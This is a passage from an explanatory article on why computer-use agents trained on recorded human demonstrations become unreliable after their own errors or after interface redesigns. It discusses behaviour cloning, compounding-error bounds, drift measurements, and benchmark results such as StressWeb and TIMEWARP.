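# Why computer-use agents trained on recorded demonstrations fail when software changes

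## How an agent learns from recordings, and what recordings leave out

A computer-use agent is an AI model that carries out tasks in websites, phone apps and desktop programs by reading the interface and issuing actions such as clicks and typing. Most current agents start from a large pretrained model, and many then learn by imitation, in which developers record people doing tasks and train the model to reproduce their actions. Sager, Meyer and colleagues (2026) reviewed 87 agents in *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* and found that imitation was the most common way to adapt a model to a particular computer environment.

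Agents trained on recorded demonstrations become less reliable when they make a mistake, a designer changes the interface, or something happens on screen that no recording contains.

### The agent's loop

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy the cheapest steel kettle on a shop's website. The agent receives the shop's home page and responds with an action, a click on the search box. The browser carries out the click, and the agent receives the new screen. It then types "steel kettle", presses Enter, sorts the results by price, opens the first product, adds it to the basket, goes to the checkout and pays. The agent receives a new screen after each action and continues until it declares the task finished or reaches a step limit. The sequence of screens, or observations, and actions is called a trajectory.

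Researchers usually describe this loop as a partially observable Markov decision process. In this model, the software is in some state, the agent observes only part of that state, each action moves the software into a new state, and a score at the end records whether the task succeeded.

The state, sₜ, is the full condition at step t. For the shop, it includes the stock database, the contents of the basket and the condition of the network. The observation, oₜ, is the part that reaches the agent, typically the current screen. In *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents*, a survey of agents for graphical user interfaces (GUIs), Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) write the probability of an observation, given the state and the previous action, as Z(oₜ | sₜ, aₜ₋₁). The transition, T(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ), gives the probability of each possible next state after action aₜ. Hu and colleagues describe transitions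 as often random, because of network delays and pages that load piece by piece, but Sager and colleagues class real computer environments as mainly deterministic, with exceptions such as the shuffle button in a music app.

The policy is the rule that picks the next action, which here is the trained model. *GUI-Libra* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) writes it as π(aₜ | ℓ, hₜ, oₜ), the probability of action aₜ given the instruction ℓ, the history hₜ of earlier observations and actions, and the current observation oₜ. The history matters because a product page may look the same whether or not a kettle is already in the basket. The reward, rₜ, is usually 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 otherwise. An ideal policy maximises the expected sum of rewards, which for this reward is the probability of completing the task.

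### Three forms of observation

A screenshot is available for almost any program that a person can use, but the agent has to work out which pixels form a button. Page code is either the raw HTML or the tree of elements that the browser builds from it. An accessibility tree is a shorter description that browsers and operating systems provide for screen readers. It lists elements with their role, name and state, for instance "button, Add to basket, enabled".

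Text can contain things that an image lacks. Sager and colleagues give the examples of items in a closed drop-down menu and a hidden label, "flight-from", that identifies the purpose of an input field. But page code is long, two buttons that look identical may have quite different code, and some components have no textual description. The choice also affects how the agent acts. An agent that works from screenshots tends to click on coordinates, while one that works from text tends to name an element, such as the button with the identifier "search".

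### What a recording contains

A recording is a trajectory made by a person and stored with the instruction. Rawles, Li and colleagues (2023) published 715,142 recordings in *Android in the Wild*. Paid raters operated simulated phones with a mouse and keyboard while the system stored screenshots and actions. Each action has four fields: its type, the point where the finger touched the screen, the point where it lifted, and any typed text. A tap is a gesture whose two points nearly coincide. The researchers asked the raters to act naturally but avoid unrelated clicks and needless scrolling.

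The collection is less varied than its size suggests. About seven in eight recordings cover Google's own apps, and those 625,542 recordings use only 306 distinct instructions.

*Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023) contains recordings of 2,350 tasks on 137 real websites, with an average of 7.3 actions per task. Each action pairs a page element with an operation (click, type or select an option). The researchers also saved the page code, layout and network traffic. A page held 1,135 elements on average, so an agent has many to choose from at each step.

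They then cleaned the recordings. They discarded 61 of the original 2,411 tasks, cut unnecessary steps from 187 of those they kept, and made the start and end points consistent, for example by leaving out the clicks that close a pop-up window. Cleaning gives the model a clearer example to copy, but it can also remove the moments when a person deals with an interruption or corrects a mistake. *On the Effects of Data Scale on UI Control Agents* (2024) introduced *AndroidControl*, a less tidy dataset with recordings from 833 apps. Its creators deliberately left in some common human errors.

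### The behaviour cloning loss

Behaviour cloning turns such recordings into training examples. At each recorded step the model receives the instruction, the history and the observation, and training raises the probability of the action that the person took. The quantity to minimise, called the loss, is

L = −Σ log π(aₜ* | ℓ, hₜ*, oₜ*)

The stars mark recorded items, and the sum runs over every step of every recording. A step adds 0.11 to the loss if the model gives the recorded action a probability of 0.9, 0.69 if the probability is 0.5, and 4.6 if it is 0.01. For language models, this procedure is usually called supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

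Neither the transition T nor the reward appears in this formula. Suppose the recorded action at the checkout is a click on "Pay", and the model gives it a probability of 0.9. The loss is the same whether the remaining 0.1 falls on "Continue shopping", on "Empty basket", or on a second "Pay" button that would have worked just as well. Every term also contains the expert's own history, so the loss doesn't depend on what the model would do after a mistake.

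Frequent actions dominate the training loss because every step counts once. In the 81,000 steps that Yang and colleagues assembled from public recordings, about 60% were clicks. Long presses were rare, and the researchers considered rare actions difficult to learn from imitation alone. When the model writes out its reasoning before it acts, the loss also covers those words. Yang and colleagues found that training on long passages of reasoning made a model substantially worse at locating the right element on the screen.

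Behaviour cloning is still popular, partly because it requires only stored recordings. Training by live interaction, as in the phone agent DigiRL and the web agent WebRL, requires running software and a way to judge success. On a real shopping site, it would also require safeguards against real purchases. Recordings cost money to collect, but other developers can reuse them, and Yang and colleagues drew their whole training set from existing public sources. Training on recordings is also comparatively stable, because the examples stay fixed and each step includes the action to imitate. An untrained agent that is rewarded only after completing a purchase has very little to learn from, because random clicking almost never leads to one.

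### Step accuracy and success rate

Developers can use recordings to test agents as well as train them. Step accuracy is the share of an agent's actions that match the recording when it is given recorded screens. Success rate is the share of tasks the agent completes in a running environment.

A test of step accuracy needs a rule for when an action matches the recorded one. Rawles and colleagues accepted a tap if it landed within 14% of the screen's size from the recorded tap, or inside the same detected element. *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents* (2026) still uses a 14% radius to score click location, but its main step score is stricter, requiring the click to land inside the target element.

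The more important difference is that a test on recorded screens returns the agent to the expert's path after every step, whatever the agent did. Suppose the agent opens an advertisement for a toaster where the expert opened the kettle page. The test counts one error, then presents the kettle page with a history that contains the correct click. *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (2026) describes this procedure, in which the evaluator rebuilds the history from the reference trajectory at every step. On the live site, the agent would be on the toaster page, with its own wrong click in its history. *UI-S1* (Lu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) identifies this switch from the expert's history to the agent's own as a basic mismatch between training and use.

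Even without that mismatch, small error rates add up. If an agent has a 95% chance of getting each step right, independently of the others, it gets through eight steps without an error only 66% of the time. In 2023, Deng and colleagues tested models on new tasks from familiar websites. The model with the highest step score got 52.0% of steps right, but it got every step right in only 5.2% of tasks. A smaller model got 50.3% of steps right and 7.1% of tasks entirely right. That difference is about five of the 252 test tasks, too few to rank the models. The models were tested on recorded pages with the expert's history supplied, so even the whole-task scores are not success rates on live sites.

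Tests on recordings can also be too harsh, because they usually credit only the action the expert chose. Rawles and colleagues point out that an app's back button and the phone's back button may do the same thing, yet a match based on distance treats them as different. Sager and colleagues cite a web agent whose task score rose from 12% on recordings to 36% when its developers evaluated it online. *UItron* (2025) reports the same pattern for Chinese mobile apps and attributes it to agents being able to recover from errors in live software. One remedy is to record several routes through each task. *ElderBench* (2026) merges different people's recordings of a task into a graph and accepts any path through it that reaches the end.

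Yang and colleagues put both problems into a single inequality:

J ≥ 1 − H · C · (1 − M − η)

J is the success rate and H is the maximum number of steps. M is the average probability that the agent gives to the recorded action on recorded screens, or its expected step accuracy. η is the average probability that it gives to other equally valid actions. C measures how much more often the agent visits any state in its own runs than that state occurs in the recordings. A high M guarantees a high J only when C is small enough, and an ordinary test on recordings doesn't measure C or η. The bound is loose, and for long tasks it can fall below zero, where it guarantees nothing. It also assumes that the agent never reaches a state missing from the recordings, so it doesn't apply to the toaster page.

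How well step accuracy predicts success depends on the test. Lu and colleagues compared models' step scores on *AndroidControl* with their success on AndroidWorld, a benchmark that runs live Android apps. They found an R² of 0.470, meaning that step scores accounted for just under half of the variation in success. When they kept the model's own outputs in the history and stopped at the first mismatch, R² rose to 0.934. *OpenCUA* (2025), however, found a clear relation between ordinary step scores and live success. Its test accepts several correct actions at a step, and its live agents had only 15 steps per task, which leaves little time to recover from errors. Step accuracy seems to predict basic competence fairly well, but it seems a much weaker guide to what an agent does after leaving the recorded path.

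### Three gaps in a recording

Some states arise only from the agent's own errors. An expert who wants a kettle does not put a toaster in the basket, so the recordings contain no example of a toaster in the basket or of taking one out. These off-trajectory states can occur even if the shop's software has not changed since the recording, because the agent's policy leads to different states from the expert's. The resulting difference between the situations in training and those in use is called covariate shift.

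Other screens did not exist when the expert made the recording. The shop may later move its "Pay" button into a side panel, or require a login before checkout. In the notation, Z or T has changed, and even an agent that copied the expert perfectly would encounter the new design. Such change over time is called non-stationarity. No number of recordings of the old site can show the agent these new screens.

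Finally, recordings miss some events by chance. The site may show a discount pop-up to one visitor in fifty, or occasionally take ten seconds to load. T and Z have not changed, but the recordings contain too few draws from them. This gap comes from stochasticity, which means that the same action in the same situation can have different results. More recordings of the same site would gradually fill the gap, but rare events can take many recordings to capture. Fifty recorded purchases would still have about a 36% chance of missing the pop-up. An unfamiliar pop-up can also cause the agent to click the wrong thing, which leaves it in a state that no expert's recording contains.

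## How small errors carry an agent outside its training data

An agent that has put a toaster in the basket by mistake has no recording to guide its next step, so a second error becomes more likely, and that error can take the agent even further from its training data. Researchers call this compounding error. They have disagreed about how fast it grows with task length, and about whether it always occurs in behaviour cloning or only in the worst case.

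### The T²ε bound

Supervised learning normally assumes that training and test examples come independently from the same distribution. That assumption fails for an agent, because its own actions determine which screens it sees next. In the classic analysis of this problem, *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010), Ross and Bagnell proved a bound on the resulting error that grows with the square of the task's length.

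Let T now stand for the number of steps in a task, instead of the transition. Let ε be the probability that the policy picks a different action from the expert, averaged over the states that the expert visits, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the theorem as

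expected cost of the policy ≤ expected cost of the expert + T²ε

The square comes from adding up the steps that follow a first mistake. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give a short version of the argument. Suppose the policy errs with probability ε at each step on the expert's path, and never finds its way back after the first error. The first error falls on step t with probability ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹, and it spoils that step and all later ones, T − t + 1 in total. The expected number of wrong steps is therefore

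Σ ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹(T − t + 1) ≤ ε(T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2

For a ten-step purchase with ε = 0.02, the sum in brackets is 55, so the agent makes up to 0.02 × 55 = 1.1 wrong steps on average. (The exact figure is 1.04.) An agent that returned to the expert's path straight after each error would make only 0.2. Longer tasks widen the difference, as these figures for ε = 0.02 show:

| Steps in the task | Wrong steps, recovering at once | Wrong steps, never recovering | Chance of at least one error |
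|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 1.04 | 18% |
| 20 | 0.4 | 3.7 | 33% |
| 50 | 1.0 | 18.8 | 64% |

For ten steps, the theorem's bound is T²ε = 2 wrong steps on average, nearly twice the 1.1 in the example. The bound is higher because ε is an average over steps, and the errors could all fall on the first one. That step would then go wrong with probability 10 × 0.02 = 0.2 and spoil all ten steps each time. A policy that errs early can therefore do much more damage than one with the same step accuracy that errs later.

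The last column of the table matters most for computer-use agents, because their reward usually depends only on finishing the task. Even if every error ruins the task, the chance of failure is at most Tε, which grows linearly with the length of the task. The quadratic growth applies to the number of wrong steps, or to tasks that give a reward at every step. Wrong steps still matter on a live site, because an agent that is lost for 19 steps out of 50 has many opportunities to order, delete or send something by mistake.

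Recovery changes the bound. Ross and colleagues proved that

expected cost of the policy ≤ expected cost of the expert + uTε

In this formula, ε is the rate of disagreement on the states that the policy visits, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. A toaster added to the basket by mistake adds little, since an expert can remove it in a step or two. A paid order may be impossible to undo, and in the worst case u is about as large as T, so the bound again grows with the square of T. A small u is not enough either, because behaviour cloning trains only on the expert's states and so doesn't guarantee a low ε on the agent's own. Even if a shop puts a "Remove" button beside every item in the basket, the agent still has to have learned when to press it. DAgger, which Ross and colleagues introduced in the same paper, asks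 the expert to label the states that the learner reaches.

Ross and Bagnell constructed a task to show that the worst-case quadratic bound is tight. But Rajaraman and colleagues point out that behaviour cloning matches the expert exactly on that task after a single recording. The task shows that a policy with error rate ε can do very badly, but not that training on recordings would produce such a policy.

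A stronger example shows that with N recordings, |S| possible states and T steps, there are tasks on which any learner falls short of the expert by an amount of order |S|T²/N, even if it can consult the expert while it acts. Behaviour cloning achieves the same rate when the expert always acts the same way in the same state, so no method does better in the worst case in this setting. But the setting treats every state separately, so a recording of one checkout teaches the learner nothing about another. A large pretrained model can carry over much of what it learns from one checkout to the next.

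### When the length of the task stops mattering

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analysed learners that do generalise in this way, and found that the cost of imitation need not depend on the length of the task at all. Their setting has n complete recordings of an expert, made in the same environment in which the policy will later act. The dependence on length disappears under four conditions:

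1. Training minimises the logarithmic loss, which is the behaviour cloning loss that developers ordinarily use.
2. The policy class, meaning the set of policies that training could produce, contains the expert's own policy. Theorists call this realisability.
3. The total reward for a task lies between 0 and some number R that stays fixed as tasks get longer.
4. The complexity of the policy class, log |Π|, also stays fixed as tasks get longer. This is usually so when a single network with the same parameters chooses the action at every step.

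If the expert always takes the same action in the same state, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

expected reward of the expert − expected reward of the policy ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ)/n

Here |Π| is the number of policies in the class, and T does not appear. In a toy example with 1,000 possible policies, 1,000 recordings, a reward of 1 for success and δ = 0.05, the trained policy's success rate is at most 8.5 percentage points below the expert's, whether the task takes ten steps or a hundred.

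The proof counts runs instead of steps. The policy and the expert behave identically until their first disagreement, so the probability that the policy leaves the expert's path during its own run equals the probability that it would disagree with the expert somewhere along the expert's run. Training can reduce the second probability, because it concerns states like those in the recordings. A run with no disagreement gets the same reward as the expert would have, and a run with a disagreement loses at most R, however badly the agent behaves afterwards. Minimising the logarithmic loss amounts to fitting the probability of whole recordings, and Foster and colleagues show that the probability of a disagreement during a run then falls in proportion to 1/n, regardless of the run's length.

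This is compatible with the older theorem because Ross and Bagnell keep ε the same as tasks get longer, while Foster and colleagues keep the number of recordings the same. Longer recordings contain more steps to learn from. Under Foster and colleagues' conditions, the average chance per step of a first disagreement shrinks as the number of steps grows.

Relaxing these conditions makes the gap depend on the task's length, T, again. If the task gives a reward at every step, R grows with T and the gap grows linearly with T. If each step also has its own policy, the gap again grows quadratically.

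An agent also needs more recordings when the expert varies from one run to the next, as human recordings do because different people take different routes through the same shop. With n recordings, the gap between the agent and such an expert shrinks in proportion to 1/√n instead of 1/n, so halving it takes four times as many recordings rather than twice as many. If the only reward comes at the end of the task, the bound on this gap still doesn't depend on the task's length.

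Computer-use agents fit most of the conditions fairly well. Their developers use the logarithmic loss, reward only the finished task and run one network at every step. Realisability is more doubtful, because a person may choose a kettle by remembering a price from five screens earlier, while the phone agent in DigiRL receives only the last two screenshots. More training would not enable that agent to reproduce such a choice reliably.

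Suppose even the best policy in the class disagrees with the expert at some rate ε₀. The guarantee for the version of behaviour cloning that counts mistakes then includes a term RTε₀, which grows with the number of steps T. More recordings do not remove this term, and in general the stated bound cannot be improved. Foster and colleagues avoid the factor T only by using a stricter measure of mismatch, taken over whole runs. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) explores several sources of such mismatch and favours interactive training, because a learner that acts during training sees the states it will meet in use and can learn to recover.

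The theorem also describes how the gap scales, but it gives little indication of the gap's size for a real model. A network with a billion 16-bit parameters has 2 to the power of 16 billion possible settings, so log |Π| is about 11 billion, and the simple bound is useless for any realistic number of recordings. Foster and colleagues use finite classes to simplify the presentation and give versions for infinite ones, but a developer still can't calculate an expected success rate from the formula.

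Their experiments support the theory where its conditions hold. They trained an expert network, recorded its runs, and trained a fresh network of the same design to imitate it, which ensures realisability. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, longer episodes did not significantly increase the gap between imitator and expert. In a third task, where the network had to close a sequence of brackets in the right order, the gap did grow with length. Longer sequences needed a more complex expert, so the fourth condition failed. Many long computer tasks are probably more like the bracket task than the walking task. An agent that compares ten kettles has to make more clicks and keep track of more information than one that compares two.

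Foster and colleagues also found that, under their conditions, no interactive method can improve on behaviour cloning's guarantee for every policy class. Some problems can still strongly favour interaction, even when they last only two steps. In one of their constructions, the expert's first action is very hard to imitate, but a mistake is easy to correct at the second step. A shopper's choice among twenty similar kettles, for example, might be hard to predict from recordings but easy to reverse. An imitator working from recordings has to learn the difficult first choice, while an interactive learner can get it wrong and learn the correction. Foster and colleagues call the example somewhat contrived, but it suggests that the length of a task matters less than whether the model can match the people it copies and how hard its mistakes are to repair.

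### Auto-UI on recorded and live screens

Auto-UI, a phone agent trained on the *Android in the Wild* recordings, did well on recorded screens and badly on live ones. The survey *Foundations and Recent Trends in Multimodal Mobile Agents* (2024) reports that its overall step accuracy on the recorded test screens was 74.27%, ranging from 68.24% to 84.58% across the parts of the dataset. *DigiRL* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tested agents on running Android emulators and reported a success rate of 17.7% for supervised training on recorded demonstrations.

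The live instructions came from the general information and web shopping parts of the same dataset. For one, the agent had to go to newegg.com, search for a "razer kraken" and select the first entry. Each attempt started from the phone's home screen, and a separate AI model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, judged whether it had succeeded. The judge's average error rate against human judgement was 2.8%, so scoring errors can't explain a gap of more than 50 points.

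The need to get every step right can explain much of the gap between the agent's 74% step accuracy and its live result of 17.7%. If each step succeeds with probability 0.7427, independently of the others, the agent gets through five steps without an error 23% of the time, six steps 17% of the time, and ten steps 5% of the time. The live result is close to the prediction for a six-step task. An agent with this step accuracy would fail most tasks even if its errors never led to an unfamiliar screen, so the gap is not, by itself, evidence of covariate shift.

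The rough match at six steps doesn't confirm that errors are independent, either. Errors tend to cluster in hard tasks. Suppose an agent gets 98% of steps right in half of its tasks and 50% in the other half, for an average of 74%. It would complete about 45% of six-step tasks without an error, but raising the average to the sixth power gives only 16%. The 2023 web results from Deng and colleagues differ in the same direction. Their model got 52.0% of steps right. If errors were independent and every task were of average length, it would have completed 0.8% of tasks without an error, but it completed 5.2%. Some of that difference arises because short tasks are easier to complete, and the rest suggests that errors cluster.

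In live software, recovering from mistakes and taking alternative routes would raise an agent's success rate above the product of its step accuracies, while unfamiliar screens, pop-ups and redesigned pages would lower it. The two tests of Auto-UI also used different mixes of tasks. These effects could nearly cancel out, so one success rate isn't enough to work out how large any of them is.

Some kinds of error are harder to recover from than others. In *You Only Look at Screens* (2023), the paper that introduced Auto-UI, the agent chose the right type of action, such as a tap or a scroll, more than 90% of the time on average. Most of its errors were in where to tap and which way to scroll. Scrolling the wrong way usually wastes one step, because the agent stays on the same page and can scroll back. A tap in the wrong place can open a different page or app, where the agent needs skills that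 the recordings may not demonstrate. Bai and colleagues show an example in which Auto-UI gets stuck in such a state, but one example can't establish how common the problem is.

### Measuring the drift

Seeing covariate shift directly requires comparing the situations an agent reaches with those its expert reaches. *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for agents that fix software bugs. These agents read files, run commands and edit code through text, so they are not computer-use agents in the narrow sense, but they also act over many steps and see the consequences. The expert was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the students were two smaller models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, trained by behaviour cloning on the expert's trajectories.

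Lauffer and colleagues chose ten bugs at random and collected 50 attempts from each model. At every turn they took the whole history up to that point and converted it with an embedding model into a list of 4,096 numbers, so that similar histories get similar lists. They then fitted a normal distribution to groups of ten histories and measured the Fréchet distance between student and expert groups. For distributions with means μ₁ and μ₂ and covariances Σ₁ and Σ₂, the squared distance is

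d² = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

It is zero when the two distributions are the same. It increases as their centres move apart or their spreads come to differ.

The distance between the students and the expert dipped slightly until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30, and then kept rising more slowly. The researchers also compared random subsets of the expert's own attempts with each other, and that distance stayed very low, so longer histories alone don't explain the growth. The students moved away from the expert during the task even though they had been trained only to imitate it.

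This is good evidence that the student drifts from the expert, but weaker evidence that the drift does harm. The history includes the agent's own written reasoning, so differences in wording can increase the distance. A student that fixes the bug by another valid route also moves away from the expert. Late turns come only from attempts that are still running, which may be the ones in trouble. Ten histories are very few for estimating a spread in 4,096 dimensions, so the shape of the curve is more reliable than its exact height.

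Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, measured drift over the course of training instead of over the course of a task. Their student was a model with 4 billion parameters that learned to fix bugs from a larger teacher. They let the student attempt 100 tasks, and at each point in its own attempts they compared the probabilities that student and teacher gave to the next piece of text. Their measure was the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence,

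D = Σ π(a | s) log[π(a | s)/π*(a | s)]

where π is the student, π* is the teacher, s is the text so far, and the sum runs over the possible next pieces a. It is zero when the two models agree completely.

Supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's trajectories lowered the divergence from about 0.27 to 0.10, but it rose again to about 0.126 as training continued on more of the teacher's trajectories. Li and colleagues conclude that they do not cover the states the student comes to visit. Overfitting to the trajectories could produce a similar rise, but the divergence stayed near 0.10 when training also included states the student had reached, which supports their reading. The rebound seems to have little practical effect. On 100 test tasks, the fine-tuned student's success rate peaked at 20% and then slipped to 19%.

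### Where desktop agents fail, and whether they can continue

For agents that operate a graphical desktop, the most direct evidence comes from *Skill-Guided Continuation Distillation for GUI Agents* (2026), by researchers at the AI company StepFun and three universities. They examined failed attempts on OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of tasks in real desktop programs with an automatic check of the final state, and found that failures were strongly concentrated early in the run. According to the T²ε argument, this is when an unrecovered error does the most damage.

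They also found that the failures fell into four recurring kinds:

- early done, where the agent declares the task complete too soon
- fixation, where it repeats an action that has no effect
- hallucinated affordance, where it looks for a menu, setting or command that the program doesn't have
- scope misjudgment, where it understands the general request but uses the wrong function

The researchers list the typical traps for individual tasks. A good example of the last kind is blocking all cookies in a browser when the user asked to block only third-party ones.

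The same mistakes recur, so it is unrealistic to treat each step as a separate draw with the same small ε. An agent that looks for a non-existent menu once will probably look for it again. But the four kinds don't all point to covariate shift. Fixation does, at least in part, since an expert seldom clicks a dead button five times and the recordings rarely show how to stop. Fixation is also common among the bug-fixing agents. When Lauffer and colleagues used an AI judge to sort their larger student's failures, it classed 58% of those that ended without a submitted fix as stuck in a loop. However, an agent can declare a task finished too early on a familiar screen, and one that invents a menu may not have learned the program. A failure in the first few steps could mean that an early slip ruined the rest, or that the agent never learned how to do the task.

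The researchers therefore tested whether models could finish a task after a bad start. They selected 142 tasks that Qwen3-VL-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, had failed. Qwen3-VL-8B took the first k steps of each task, and another model then took over without any hints. The researchers repeated the test for every k from 1 to 20. The percentages below are the share of the 142 tasks that the second model completed.

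| Model taking over | After 1 step | After 10 steps | After 20 steps | Average over all k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.3% | 64.1% | 47.2% | 63.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 62.0% | 59.9% | 47.9% | 56.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 20.4% | 28.2% | 30.3% | 27.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 12.7% | 16.9% | 26.1% | 18.9% |

Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct completed 18.9% of the tasks on average, compared with 32.7% on the full benchmark. This gap reflects both the bad start and the difficulty of the tasks, which are harder than average for the model because the researchers chose ones that a model of the same family had failed. The results by depth suggest that difficulty accounts for more of the gap. After a single step, the screen is still close to the clean starting point, yet the model succeeded in only 18 of the 142 tasks. After 20 steps, it succeeded in 37. If unfamiliar states were its main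 problem, its results should have become worse with depth.

The researchers argue that weaker models lack a coherent plan of their own, and that the earlier steps bring them to the relevant part of the program. This can only be part of the explanation for Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, because the earlier steps came from a model of the same size and family, so continuing from them is close to a second attempt by the same agent.

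Claude Sonnet 4.6's results are better evidence that a bad start does harm. On the same tasks, it completed 114 when it took over after one step and 67 when it took over after 20. The researchers attribute the fall to accumulated mistakes that even a strong model can't fully undo. Some of those mistakes may have done lasting damage, such as overwriting a file, which would cause even an agent familiar with the resulting screen to fail. A late start may also have left too few steps to finish. To isolate the effect of unfamiliar states, a test would have to start the same model on the same task from both a clean screen and an off-trajectory one. Any damage would have to be repairable, and the off-trajectory run would need as many extra steps as the repair requires.

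## How a redesigned interface breaks a learned policy

A redesign can change how a page looks, the code behind it, or the steps a task requires. The effect of each change depends on whether the policy has learned positions, labels or a fixed order of actions.

### Appearance, page code and workflow

A change of appearance moves, resizes or recolours an element without changing its function, and it harms a policy that has learned positions. If the search box was in the top right corner in every recording, the rules "click near the top right" and "click the search box" fit the recordings equally well, so they have the same behaviour cloning loss. *GUI-Perturbed* (2026) tested models on zoomed pages and found that some clicked on whatever was now in the target's old place. A further round of training on either altered or real screens did not improve the models' accuracy. Websites routinely change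 layouts and run seasonal themes, so an agent whose training has ended can become less reliable over time.

Training on varied layouts sometimes works. *A Systematic Study of Behavioral Cloning for Scientific Data Annotation* (2026) took a small model that had learned to mark moving dots in one layout and trained it further on 4,000 recordings from eight layouts. Its accuracy then averaged 26.6% on three unseen layouts, compared with 23.2% on the original. This was a fairly easy test, because the unseen layouts were new combinations of familiar features, such as a light theme with the panel on the left.

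A developer can also rewrite a page's code without changing what a person sees. This doesn't affect an agent that works from screenshots, but an agent that works from text may have learned to look for a particular label, such as the hidden "flight-from" on a travel site, and it loses that cue if the label changes. Conversely, a page can look completely different while its code still describes the same buttons and fields. *Affora* (2026) displayed five interface components in sixteen themes and six layouts, and agents succeeded in every attempt at the extreme combinations it tested. However, success varied with the software library that supplied the components, and operating a single component is much easier than completing a purchase.

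A workflow change alters which actions a task needs, or their order. In *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) built an extreme example of a policy with a fixed order of actions. For each task, they stored a successful run by a leading model, then replayed its clicks and keystrokes with a script that took no input from the screen. On OSWorld, where each desktop task starts from the same state every time, the script completed 71.1% of tasks and the model 70.6%.

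The script does so well because it only has to copy one successful run. If the model completes a task with probability p and the researchers record k attempts, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With p = 0.5 and k = 3, that chance is 87.5%. Once a successful run is stored, replaying it will work every time in software that never varies.

On DigiWorld, a set of 15 mobile apps whose stored data, visual theme and starting screen vary, the script scored 6.9% and the model 45.7%. The script succeeded mainly at simple navigation, such as opening a contacts list, where the button had not moved. Some of its failures come from the changed data, since a script that selects the third message fails if the right message is now fifth. A trained policy sees the screen and can adjust, so the script is the worst case. Its result also shows that a high score in fixed software is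 weak evidence that an agent can cope with a redesign.

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *StressWeb*, compared several kinds of change on the same 149 tasks across ten websites. They tested eight general-purpose models, each of which received both screenshots and page code, and measured the share of intermediate checkpoints that the models passed. The averages over the eight models are:

| Change to the website | Checkpoints passed |
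|---|---|
| None | 53.9% |
| Page code with split text, hidden elements and decoys | 49.9% |
| Elements shifted, rotated or resized | 45.8% |
| Some buttons need a double click, and the page says so | 31.3% |
| Some buttons need a double click, with no notice | 26.2% |

People passed every checkpoint under all five conditions. With the unannounced double click, people needed 7.7 steps on average, while the models used about 91 of the 100 steps allowed. Even with a written notice on the page, the models regained only a small part of the performance they had lost.

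The order of the rows depends partly on how strong the researchers made each change, and a model with two views of the page can use one to make up for damage to the other. Redesigns also rarely require a double-click where a single click used to work. Still, the models did much better when their view of the page was altered than when a familiar action no longer had its usual effect. They had not been trained on recordings of these sites, so their habit of single-clicking came from general training.

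### Three websites in six versions

Redesigns are hard to study on live websites because the content often changes along with the design. In *TIMEWARP*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) therefore built three websites, each with six interchangeable designs. Wiki is an encyclopedia, News is a news archive in the style of the BBC, and Shop lists about 1.18 million products taken from Amazon. Versions 1 to 5 of each site imitate web design from about 2000 to 2025, and version 6 is a simple design from no particular period.

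Each site's content and the 231 goals are the same in all six versions, which gives 1,386 tasks. For one goal, the agent must report the colour of a particular USB adapter. For another, it starts on Wiki and must order the cheapest nuts available and report the confirmation code.

The versions differ in all three ways:

- **Appearance:** Wiki's search box is at the bottom of the page in version 1 and at the top in version 6.
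- **Page code:** the accessibility tree of a Shop page averages 769 tokens, or pieces of text, in version 6 and 3,069 in version 5.
- **Workflow:** in version 5 of News, the agent has to click an icon before it can type a search. Shop's early versions put product details on separate pages, while versions 4 and 5 put them in tabs on the same page.

These differences occur together, so a drop in score between versions measures the effect of the whole redesign, but not how much each change contributed. Wiki also changes much less than Shop, and its accessibility trees vary in length by only about 10%.

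People completed 97.1% of the tasks in every version, which suggests that the redesigns did not make the goals harder for a person to reach. The figure is less exact than it looks, because participants first tried each task in one randomly chosen version, then retried only their failures and the harder tasks in all six versions. The equal scores therefore depend partly on the assumption that a task that is easy in one version is easy in the others.

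### Training on a single version

Ishmam and Marino used 128 of the goals for training and 103 for testing. Their main student was Qwen-3 4B, an open-weight language model with 4 billion parameters, which took the accessibility tree as input. For this comparison, they trained it with a form of behaviour cloning that also covers the expert's written reasoning. The table gives its success rates in per cent.

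| Trained on | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 | Version 5 | Version 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 22.0 | 18.4 | 19.4 | 20.7 | 18.8 | 23.0 |
| Version 1 | 23.0 | 19.1 | 16.5 | 15.2 | 9.7 | 12.9 |
| Version 5 | 13.6 | 18.8 | 15.5 | 16.8 | 20.1 | 17.8 |
| Versions 1 to 5 | 31.7 | 30.4 | 31.7 | 31.3 | 31.0 | 29.7 |

The agent trained on version 1 did steadily worse from version 1 to version 5, then slightly better on the simple version 6. Its score fell from 23.0% on version 1 to 9.7% on version 5, partly because version 5 is harder, as the untrained model also scored 3.2 points lower there. Subtracting that difference leaves a loss of about 10 points from the change of version. The same calculation for the agent trained on version 5 and tested on version 1 also gives about 10 points. With 103 test goals, each score has a standard error of roughly two to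 four points, so the two matching estimates are better evidence together than either is alone.

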